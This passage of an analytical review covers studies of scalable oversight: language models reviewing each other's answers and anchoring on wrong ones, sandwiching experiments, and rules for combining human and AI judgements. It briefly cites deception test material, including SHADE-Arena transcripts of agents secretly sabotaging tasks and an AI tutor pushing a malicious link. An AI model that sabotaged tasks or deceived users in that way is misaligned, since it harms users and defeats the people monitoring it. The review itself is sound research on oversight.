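A model's draft made the reviews by OpenAI's contractors more comprehensive, but it didn't help these developers find more planted issues. The strength of each model relative to the people editing its draft could explain the difference. CriticGPT was much better than the contractors at finding bugs, so contractors who kept most of its draft did better than they would have alone. ChatGPT found slightly fewer of the planted issues than the developers did, so they had less to gain from its draft. In both studies, the team did about as well as its stronger member.

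Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the AI review only after they have submitted their own. Researchers could use the same order to measure both kinds of contribution. The first version of a person's review would show what that person catches independently, and the final version would show which of the AI reviewer's comments the person deletes. The first version might understate what people can catch, because someone who knows an AI review is coming may not try as hard.

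## When one model reviews another model's answer

Language models can also give up their own findings after they see someone else's work. Zhang and Shrestha measured this by having 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, review each other's answers. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters (a rough measure of size). They answered 2,500 questions in mathematics, 2,500 in general knowledge, 832 in programming and 901 in reasoning, and a program graded every answer.

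In each of 48 pairs of models, one model (the author) answered a question, and the other (the reviewer) read the question and the author's full answer. The reviewer's prompt included a warning that the answer could be right or wrong, and instructions to keep it if it was correct and fix it otherwise. The reviewer's response became the final answer. The two models then swapped roles, giving 96 author-reviewer combinations. Each model also answered every question alone.

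This is a harsher test than asking for a list of flaws. Someone can ignore a false alarm on a list, but here the reviewer's answer replaces the author's even when the reviewer is wrong.

### Two ways to measure the gain

Most studies of this kind compare the final answer with the author's first attempt. Zhang and Shrestha add a second comparison:

gain over the author = accuracy of the final answers − accuracy of the author alone

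gain over the stronger model = accuracy of the final answers − accuracy of the stronger model alone

In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B alone answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, and Qwen3-8B alone answered 80.6%. When Qwen reviewed Llama's answers, about 74% of the final answers were correct, which is 33.2 points higher than Llama alone but 6.4 points lower than Qwen alone. Asking Qwen alone would have given better answers for less money, so the gain over Llama by itself makes the review look more useful than it was.

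A strong reviewer can greatly improve on a weaker author's answers by discarding them and writing its own, which Zhang and Shrestha call capability transfer. The review has added something only if the final answers are better than those the stronger model produces alone. When the weaker model reviews, the author is the stronger model, so the gain over the author is also the gain over the stronger model alone.

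### Nine successes in 96 directions

The table counts a difference as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the author | +7.6 points | −1.6 points |
| Average gain over the stronger model | −3.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Clearly better than the author | 42 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Clearly worse than the author | 1 of 48 | 22 of 48 |
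| Clearly better than the stronger model alone | 1 of 48 | 8 of 48 |

Review beat the stronger model in only nine of the 96 directions, and the weaker model was the reviewer in eight of those. Some of the nine may be due to chance, since about two directions would look clearly better even if review made no difference anywhere.

All nine successes were in mathematics and knowledge. Results were worst in programming, where accuracy fell by 12 points when Llama-3.2-3B reviewed Qwen3-8B's code. Weaker reviewers also made answers clearly worse more often when they were far behind, in 10 of the 13 pairs with a gap of 14 points or more, compared with 12 of the other 35.

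The headroom averaged 7.5 points, but it poorly predicted which reviews would work. Among pairs with similar accuracy gaps, Zhang and Shrestha found no detectable link between headroom and better results, although the estimate is imprecise.

Their counts also show where the points went:

| Change from the stronger model alone, in points | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
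| Right answers that only the weaker model had, kept | +5.8 | +1.4 |
| Right answers that only the stronger model had, lost | −9.8 | −2.5 |
| Net change where both were right or both wrong alone | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Total | −3.1 | −1.6 |

A stronger reviewer achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement because it kept most of the weaker model's right answers. It also left many wrong answers in place, and the resulting loss was larger than the gain. A weaker reviewer lost fewer of the stronger model's right answers but added very few of its own.

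### Following the answer on the page

One question was how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of primes. The largest is 31², or 961, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when working alone. When it reviewed Llama's answer, it correctly wrote that the primes go up to 31, but then copied Llama's list without the 31 and answered 10.

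This pull towards an answer already seen is called anchoring. On questions that the reviewer, but not the author, had answered correctly when working alone, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and only 17% of the time when it was the weaker one. When the weaker reviewer's correct answer was lost, the final answer was usually the author's wrong one. The raters who saw Sonnet's verdict on the film question gave up their answer in a similar way.

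The reviewers might have dropped right answers just because they looked at the question twice. To test this, Zhang and Shrestha showed some reviewers their own earlier answer instead of the author's. In mathematics, reviewers who saw their own answer kept 467 of the 468 right answers that only they had, while reviewers who saw the author's answer kept 306. On knowledge questions, they kept 449 of 493 and 218 of 493, respectively. So a reviewer tends to keep whatever answer it is given, and it does well when that answer is its own.

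Telling reviewers to solve the question first didn't help. They kept 55% of these right answers with that instruction, compared with 61% under the original wording. Reviewers that wrote down the right answer first almost always kept it (143 of 144 times), but they often failed to write it down because the author's answer was already in the prompt. When a reviewer wrote down a different answer from the one it had given alone, it chose the author's answer more than half the time. In mathematics, reviewers often skipped solving the question first. A model's independent answer therefore has to come from a separate run that doesn't include the other model's work.

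### Successful reviewers break fewer right answers

In 26 pairs, the two models were less than 8 points apart. When the weaker model reviewed, seven of these pairs beat the stronger model and seven did clearly worse. The two groups had similar headroom (8.7 and 7.4 points), and the reviewers' own right answers survived about equally often (23% and 25%). But when only the author had the right answer, the successful reviewers kept it 92% of the time, and the harmful ones kept it 72% of the time.

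Suppose a weaker model reviews a stronger model's answers, the two are 4 points apart in accuracy, and the headroom is 8 points, meaning that the weaker model is the only one right on 8% of the questions. The stronger model is then the only one right on 12%. If a quarter of the weaker model's unique right answers make it into the final answers, they add 2 points. A reviewer that keeps 92% of the stronger model's unique right answers loses about 1 point, for a net gain of about 1 point, while one that keeps 72% loses about 3.4 points, for a net loss of about 1.4 points.

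The successful reviewers still failed to use more than three quarters of the right answers that only they had. They improved the results overall because they changed few answers that were already right.

### Choosing between two independent answers

If reading the author's answer causes the problem, both models can answer separately and a separate system can choose between their answers. Zhang and Shrestha built a selector, a small statistical model that predicts which answer is more likely to be right based on features such as the probability each model assigned to its own words, the length of each answer and whether the answers agree. They trained a separate selector for each pair of models on questions with known answers and tested it on other questions.

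They also tried JEV, a paid judging service built on a language model. It reads the question and both answers and estimates which answer is right. The figures below come from a slightly smaller set of questions than the earlier ones.

| Method | Gain over the stronger model | Cost relative to the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews weaker | −3.0 points | 2.8 times |
| Weaker model reviews stronger | −1.6 points | 2.6 times |
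| Selector | +1.2 points | 1.9 times |
| JEV | +4.1 points | 1.9 times, plus a small fee |
| Oracle combination | +7.6 points | – |

The selector was clearly better than the stronger model in 19 pairs and clearly worse in none, and it was never clearly worse than review. Its gain was small, only about 15% of the headroom, and it needs questions with known answers. A rule that doesn't need them, picking the answer whose words had the higher average probability, scored 3.7 points below the stronger model.

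The cost advantage is less certain than the accuracy advantage. Reviewers must read the author's whole answer, which makes review expensive if reading a word costs as much as writing one. If writing a word costs four times as much as reading one, the selector costs 89% as much as review by the stronger model and 98% as much as review by the weaker one.

JEV recovered more than half of the headroom, but it may choose well partly because it can work out the answers itself. In that case, some of the 4.1 points would be capability transfer from JEV, and a fair comparison would include a model as capable as JEV answering alone.

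### What a second attempt might recover

Each model always picked its most probable next word, a setting called greedy decoding, so it had one fixed answer to each question. The study therefore has no control in which the same model answers twice. Some of the 7.5 points of headroom probably come from questions that the stronger model would get right on a second, slightly different attempt. A selector that chose between two attempts by the stronger model might also gain 1.2 points.

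Luck could also exaggerate the 17% result. That figure covers only questions that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong, and some of these were probably lucky answers that the weaker model wouldn't repeat with a reworded prompt. Showing a reviewer its own answer doesn't test for this, because the reviewer can copy the lucky answer. A better control would have the reviewer solve the question from scratch.

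Anchoring appears across all questions, not only the selected ones. Two models working alone gave the same answer 42% of the time. After review, the final answer matched the author's 58% of the time when the stronger model reviewed and 69% when the weaker one did. Selecting lucky questions doesn't explain the losses in overall accuracy either.

None of the 12 models is a frontier model, and Zhang and Shrestha turned off extended reasoning in the main experiments for the models that offer it. In a check on 500 mathematics questions, they turned it on for Qwen3-8B, which then answered 482 correctly on its own, up from 414. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's answers, it kept 93% of the correct answers that it had reached alone and Llama had not, up from 77%, but its overall score was still 2.8 percentage points lower than when it worked alone.

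They also let three Qwen3 models review each other with extended reasoning on. Each model got at least 96% right alone, so review could do little to help or harm accuracy. But when only the reviewer had been right alone, it kept its right answer in just 24 of 48 cases, whereas it kept the author's answer in 47 of the 48 cases where only the author had been right. Anchoring may therefore persist in better models, though 48 cases of each kind are too few to show how strongly.

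### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

The best evidence on more capable models comes from *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They gave 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex running on GPT-5.5. The reviewer read the problem and the draft program, then had to return a final program without running any code.

| Author | Reviewer | Programs that passed (of 116) | Failures fixed | Working programs broken |
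|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| Codex | None | 83 | – | – |
| Codex | Codex | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 104 | 26 | 5 |

Claude's reviews raised the pass rate of Codex's programs from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Claude working alone reached 91.4% at about half the cost per problem. Codex's review of its own drafts accounted for 15 of the 21 extra passes that Claude's reviews produced. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading software from reading the program.

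Codex, the weaker reviewer, fixed three of the ten programs that Claude had got wrong. Claude also fixed three when it reviewed its own work, but Codex broke ten more working programs.

In one case, Codex replaced a working solution with a different algorithm that failed. The prompt may have encouraged such rewrites, since every reviewer had to submit a program but did not have to decide first whether the draft needed changing. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding that decision. A reviewer that could run tests would probably also break fewer working solutions. The sample is small, and the harm from Codex's reviews is barely statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046).

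### Letting the stronger model decide

A weaker reviewer can't overwrite a right answer if the stronger model writes the final version. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer, a weak model criticize the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic doesn't have to solve the problem, and a general remark, such as a reminder to check a boundary case, may be enough.

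On 60 problems from the American mathematics competition AIME, Qwen3-8B scored 71.67% (43 problems) alone and 75.00% (45 problems) after criticism from the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 40% alone. Even if the criticism corrected two answers and spoiled none, a difference at least this large would arise by chance half the time (p = 0.5). When the model had two or four attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, the criticism made no difference to the score.

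The gain on a set of difficult science questions was also small (50.5% to 52.0%). On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, the gain was much larger (61.6% to 72.1%). This beats the stronger model alone, but the stronger model also got a second try, and Jin and colleagues didn't compare this with having it revise its answer without any criticism.

Their own results suggest that much of the gain came from revising. With four attempts per question, the strong model solved 72.3% of the IFEval items on its own and 84.6% with the weak critic. They then reused a single criticism for all four attempts, choosing, where possible, one that had turned a right answer wrong. The strong model still solved 81.6%, which preserves about three quarters of the gain, so the critic's insight can't explain most of it.

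Jin and colleagues also trained strong models on the weak critic's feedback. Average accuracy on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. They kept a criticism for training only if the revised answer was correct, which requires an answer key. The training results therefore don't show what a weak critic could do on problems whose answers nobody knows.

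### Judging one criticism at a time

A weaker model might be more useful for checking a stronger model's criticisms than for writing its own. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight models write mathematics questions, answer each other's questions and point out specific errors. For each alleged error, other models read a short debate between the critic and the model that had written the answer, then judged whether the error was real. People decided the cases where the judges disagreed.

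GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, using GPT-5.4's judgments as the ground truth. But GPT-5.4 agreed with GPT-3.5's verdicts on 95.3% of the criticisms. Marro and colleagues conclude that checking a specific claim is much easier than answering the question.

The 95.3% is less impressive than it looks because most of the criticisms were right. The judges unanimously upheld 566 (92%) of the 618 claims that an answer was wrong. On a similar mix, a model that accepted every criticism would score about as well as GPT-3.5. A fairer test would include as many false criticisms as true ones.

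The debates also made some cases easy to judge, because the model that had written the answer sometimes admitted its mistake. In one such case, five judges upheld the criticism, but GPT-3.5 voted to reject it even though its own explanation called the criticism valid.

Even a reliable judge of criticisms would only filter the ones it was given, as OpenAI's contractors did with CriticGPT's drafts, so it would never see a flaw that the stronger reviewer had failed to mention.

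## Sandwiching and tests of people and AI on the same items

Sandwiching uses existing models to study how well people can check a model that knows more than they do, a question left open by experiments in which models review each other. The model sits between two groups of people. The non-experts know less about the task than the model does, at least in some respects, and try to get good results by working with it. The experts, who know enough to judge those results, supply the answer key but don't help the non-experts.

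The idea goes back to Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which proposed practising on models that already outdo people at a particular task. For example, a model could read a whole research paper and answer questions about it, while non-experts see only the abstract. People who have read the whole paper would then provide the correct answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to people who ask a model to build software but can't check the code themselves. It measures success by how close the results of non-experts' supervision come to those of experts' supervision.

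### What averages leave out

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first sandwiching experiment, a proof of concept. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. A five-minute limit on QuALITY made the task hard enough that they needed help. The experiment compared people alone, the model alone, and people who could consult the model. It was meant to show that careful people do badly on these tasks alone and much better with the model's help, since sandwiching makes sense only if both are true.

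Averages like these measure how well the team performs, but they don't show how many of the model's errors people would catch. Suppose people alone answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, the model alone answers 65, and people with the model answer 75. Perhaps people knew the answers to 10 questions that the model got wrong, and trusted their own answers on exactly those. Or perhaps they knew nothing that the model didn't, but their follow-up questions got it to correct 10 of its own mistakes. In the second case, people made no unique catches, and a second attempt by the model might have fixed the same mistakes.

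The average scores for people alone and the model alone only narrow the headroom to between 0 and 35 questions. Finding the actual number requires both sides' independent answers to each question. A time limit can also hide unique catches that a real reviewer would make, because a person who fails a reading question after five minutes may catch the model's mistake after twenty.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

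Three more recent studies collected answers from people and AI on the same items. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. High-quality human raters supplied the answer key. An AI rater searched the web, picked out evidence and judged whether the sentence was accurate, repeating this 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

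The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people who did the same task without its help averaged 75.1% individually, and their majority verdicts were right 80.6% of the time. Jain and colleagues then combined the two by keeping the AI verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise using the people's majority verdict.

The rule sent 280 sentences to people, who judged 71.3% of them correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater. This produced a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3% (p = 0.012). People must therefore have had at least 30 unique catches among these sentences, and probably more, since they will also have misjudged some that the AI rater got right.

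Random variation in the AI rater's answers is unlikely to explain the gain, because each verdict combined up to 50 runs. Another 50 runs would change the majority only where the vote was almost tied. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds gave the highest accuracy on the same sentences. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI rater alone, so the existence of a gain doesn't depend on choosing 62%.

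### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance

The study then tested whether people did better on the uncertain sentences when they could see parts of the AI rater's work. One group worked without help, and nine others each saw a different selection of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. People over-rely on an assistant if, on the cases it gets wrong, they do worse with it than without it.

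People who saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict were right on about 85% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But they did significantly worse than people without help on the sentences it had misjudged, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A group that saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts showed no over-reliance, but didn't benefit either.

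Showing people the search results and quoted evidence, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that improved their overall accuracy. With this help, people were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI rater had judged correctly. On the sentences it had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

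When people with this evidence judged the uncertain sentences, the combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that increase, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the individual accuracy of people without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI rater's gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing people everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Assistance that helps beginners may therefore make experienced reviewers less accurate.

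### A small gain across nine sources

The same approach did much worse on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave 1,886 questions from nine sources to GPT-5-mini and to 420 people recruited online. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception by AI assistants. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and three to five people usually answered it too.

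On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. The 19-point accuracy gap implies that only the model was right on about 28%. The best rule for choosing between them reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone. Three of those four came from a single set of factual questions whose answers people could look up.

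A gain of four questions could easily be luck. Xu and colleagues put the study's power to detect an effect of that size at 5.4%. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive about 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the study could barely distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from zero.

The rules relied on GPT-5-mini's confidence, which on some tasks was almost unrelated to whether its answers were right. Researchers often measure how well confidence predicts correctness with AUROC, the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. On questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, all 39 ways of estimating the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5. People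 did catch deception that the model missed, but the rules couldn't use its confidence to decide when to ask them.

On 122 test questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers, with explanations, raised individual accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and people adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time.

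Another kind of assistance split each question into smaller ones and asked people only about those where the model was unsure. It failed on all 17 deception questions. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model broke the task into questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of them addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people couldn't catch the deception by answering them.

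People in the unassisted group could also use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI. Some of the 8.9% may therefore be errors that another AI model caught.

### The smaller of the two shares

Shi and colleagues ran the largest comparison. Their 3,957 items come from eight datasets, which cover cultural and factual knowledge, reasoning, bias, unsafe plans for household robots and deception by AI systems. 416 people gave 35,613 judgements, some with help from a model and some without. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its final answer.

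For Sonnet and the unassisted committees, the headroom was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. An oracle combination would therefore beat Sonnet by 12.7 points and the committees by 15.5, so the most that anyone could gain over the better of the two is 12.7 points. In general:

possible gain over the better source = the smaller of headroom and risk

The formula holds because, of the answers that only one source got right, the better source got the larger share. The other source can add only the remaining, smaller share.

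The distinction matters most when the AI is weak. On 240 factual questions, a small model called Qwen3.5-9B was right on only 7.9%, while the committees were right on 80.4%. An oracle would have been right on 81.7%, so the headroom was 73.8 points, but the oracle's gain over the committees alone was only 1.3 points. Reporting the 73.8 points as the benefit of combining people and AI would be misleading, because nearly all of that gain comes from using the committees instead of Qwen.

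People can also add more to Sonnet than a second model can. On the 3,163 test items, Gemini (64.9%) and the human committees (64.6%) were almost equally accurate. An oracle choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would reach 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for one choosing between Sonnet and the committees. The difference arises because people's errors correlate less with a model's (0.41) than the two models' errors do with each other (0.60).

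However, the study chose tasks on which models do badly. It admitted a dataset only if a screening model scored below 70%. It rejected a dataset on detecting hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%, which left headroom of at most 4.2%. The 12.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often people would correct a model on typical work.

### Assistance and the model's mistakes

Shi and colleagues tested whether help from a model improves people's judgements, as the DeepMind study did. One group saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. The other worked through a list of smaller questions from Gemini, which had already filled in the answers it was confident about.

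| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy when the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Committee accuracy when the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change when the model was right, in points | +7.3 | +11.5 |
| Headroom without help | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Headroom with help | 7.1% | 8.0% |

The last row is the model's error rate multiplied by the committee's accuracy on those errors. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, and the committees were right on 20.6% of those, or 7.1% of all items. With Sonnet's help, the committees lost more than two fifths of their unique catches, while their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help, 61.7% with it). With Gemini's help, their accuracy rose to 64.5% even though they corrected far fewer of its errors.

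Withholding the model's confidence and shuffling its candidates didn't prevent over-reliance. On the deception questions in a dataset called Liar's Bench, when Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. The rationales may have revealed which candidate Sonnet favoured. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three people who judged this without help called it deceptive. Sonnet stated flatly that the reply was truthful in its rationale for the opposite view, but began its rationale for the correct view with "one could argue". Two of the three people who read these rationales chose the wrong answer.

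Gemini's smaller questions often left people little to answer. On the cultural questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the answers in advance. People could change these answers, but in 86.5% of sessions they didn't have to answer anything themselves.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. The study collected data for each condition separately and has no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed. On the factual and cultural questions, the assistants also couldn't search the web, but the models that supplied the benchmark answers could. Accuracy on the factual questions fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's candidates, and the drop might have been smaller with a better-informed assistant.

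Language models seem to anchor much as people do, since they also tend to drop their own right answers after seeing a wrong one. The DeepMind results suggest that showing people the evidence without the verdict could reduce anchoring. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this, or asking people to commit to an answer before they see the model's.

### Choosing between people and AI

To test how much of the 12.7 points anyone can actually gain, Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations that varied the dataset, the measure of confidence, the way of rescaling confidence, and the pairing of people and models. In each configuration, they applied up to three rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's. One picked the more confident source, another used the person's answer whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold, and the third estimated each source's chance of being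 right from both confidence scores.

On average, the best rule in each configuration scored 0.3 points below the better single source. That is a poor result, especially because the study chose each best rule by its performance on the test items, which makes the rule look better than it would on new ones. But the comparison is demanding because it assumes that a team knows in advance whether people or the model will be more accurate on a given dataset, which teams often don't know.

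Using Sonnet for every item is a more practical baseline. Across all test items, choosing the source whose answers agreed more with one another raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%, a small but statistically significant gain. The table compares this with the other two studies.

| Study | AI alone | People's majority answers | Only people right | Gain over AI alone from combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
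| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 1.6% to 12.3% | 1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 8.9% | 0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet, test items) | 67.0% | 64.6% | 12.1% | 0.9 points |

The range in the first row comes from the accuracies. The people must have made at least the 30 unique catches that produced the gain, and they can't have corrected more than the 12.3% of sentences that the AI rater got wrong. The fact-checking rule therefore achieved at least an eighth of the possible gain, while the rules in the other two studies achieved less than a tenth. The fact-checking study had a single type of task, and its AI rater was less confident when it was likely to be wrong. People's accuracy fell less on the same sentences, so the rule could use the AI rater's confidence to identify where people would do better.

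Confidence is a weaker guide in the third study. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, while agreement within the human committees scored 0.64. Those values are better than chance, but a rule for choosing between the AI and the committee also needs them to be uncertain about different items. On unsafe plans for household robots, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where all three people were right. The rule broke ties in favour of the AI, so it lost all 39 corrections. A rule fitted to Gemini's results always chose Gemini, so it missed all 418 items on which only the committee was right.

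Another approach is to use the question itself to decide whether a person or the model should answer. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at spotting an assistant that tried to coax personal information out of a user, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues turned this and similar patterns into written instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which then assigned each question. Averaged over the eight datasets, this scored 1.1 points lower than using the model for every question, a difference that could be due to chance. Patterns that look clear in one set of disagreements evidently don't carry over reliably to another.

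### How much of the headroom could be guessing

The actual gain was less than one point out of a possible 12.7, either because the rules are bad at finding the catches that only people made, or because many of those catches took no particular skill and no rule could predict them.

Guessing is the easiest way to get catches of the second kind. On two-choice questions, someone who tosses a coin will be right on about half of the items that the model gets wrong. Shi and colleagues don't correct for this. Two of their datasets are especially vulnerable because the committees scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. They scored 46.1% on Attune, in which people pick the chatbot reply that a user preferred, and 46.9% on Liar's Bench.

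| Test items | Wrong answers by Sonnet | Of these, committee right | Expected from a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attune (412) | 192 | 70 | 96 |
| Liar's Bench (371) | 198 | 55 | 99 |

These 125 catches are about a third of the headroom on all the test items. Flipping a coin would have produced more, so the count is no evidence of skill. But the committees weren't necessarily guessing. Their mistakes overlapped with Sonnet's in a way that coin flips wouldn't, so they were probably responding to some of the same misleading features.

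The DeepMind study has a milder form of the same problem. People without help were right on 61.5% of the uncertain sentences that the AI rater had misjudged, but the scoring recognised only two verdicts, so most of those catches could also be guesses. Guessing can't explain the overall gain, because people who only guessed would have scored well below the AI rater's 60.5% on the sentences they received.

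#### Leaning towards one answer

Some catches reflect a reviewer's general leaning rather than insight into particular items. On one group of robot tasks, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. But the committees also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that they accepted, so the people were more cautious overall. Avoiding 48 unsafe acceptances is worth 15 unnecessary refusals, but a prompt that made Sonnet more cautious might have had a similar effect. The study didn't compare the two at the same false-alarm rate.

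By contrast, when the items were an AI system's reports about its share trades, people flagged fewer as deceptive than Sonnet did. People cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet had flagged, while Sonnet cleared two honest reports that people had flagged. Sonnet caught every deceptive report that people caught, plus four that they missed.

Each cultural question lists several proposed answers to mark true or false, and 93% of the questions have exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, the committees were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and the committees in 20. The 96 catches are about a quarter of the headroom on the test items. Telling Sonnet that there is usually only one true answer might have corrected many of these errors without human help.

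#### Errors in the answer key

The answer key can also create false catches. SHADE-Arena is a set of transcripts in which AI agents may be secretly sabotaging a task. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript as deceptive only if the sabotage succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed counts as innocent. A model that notices the failed attempt is marked wrong, and a person who overlooks it is credited with a unique catch. Shi and colleagues, who also used these transcripts, found at least one such case. They required their labels to be at least 90% accurate, so a fair number of their 3,957 items could contain similar mistakes.

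#### Committees and unstable answers

Taking a vote among three people improves accuracy, so a committee could have unique catches that one person wouldn't. The study also scored people individually. Weighted by dataset size, one person's average accuracy on the test items was about 59%, nearly six points below the committees'. But using individuals instead of committees lowers the headroom only from 12.1% to about 11.7%. Voting helped people mostly on items that Sonnet already got right, so it explains little of the headroom.

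Comparisons between conditions are more sensitive to the number of voters. In the original data, each factual question had about seven unassisted answers but only three assisted ones, and this difference alone made assistance look harmful. Shi and colleagues discovered this and discarded the older answers.

Sonnet's answers can also change from one attempt to the next. Using the most common of five answers reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. On the cultural questions, 33 of the committees' roughly 134 unique catches were on items where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. A fresh set of five might have produced the right answer on some of those. By contrast, all five of Sonnet's answers were wrong on each of the 39 unsafe robot tasks described earlier, which make up most of the committees' about 51 unique catches in that dataset. Asking Sonnet again would probably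 have corrected few of these, although a different prompt might have corrected more.

The study has no repeat-run control, so nobody knows how many of the committees' unique catches Sonnet would recover in another five answers. A second committee of three people could also judge the same items. If it corrected mostly the same errors as the first, those corrections would probably reflect something people consistently see and Sonnet doesn't, and a better rule might predict them. If it corrected a largely different set, much of the 12.7% would be luck, which no rule could predict.
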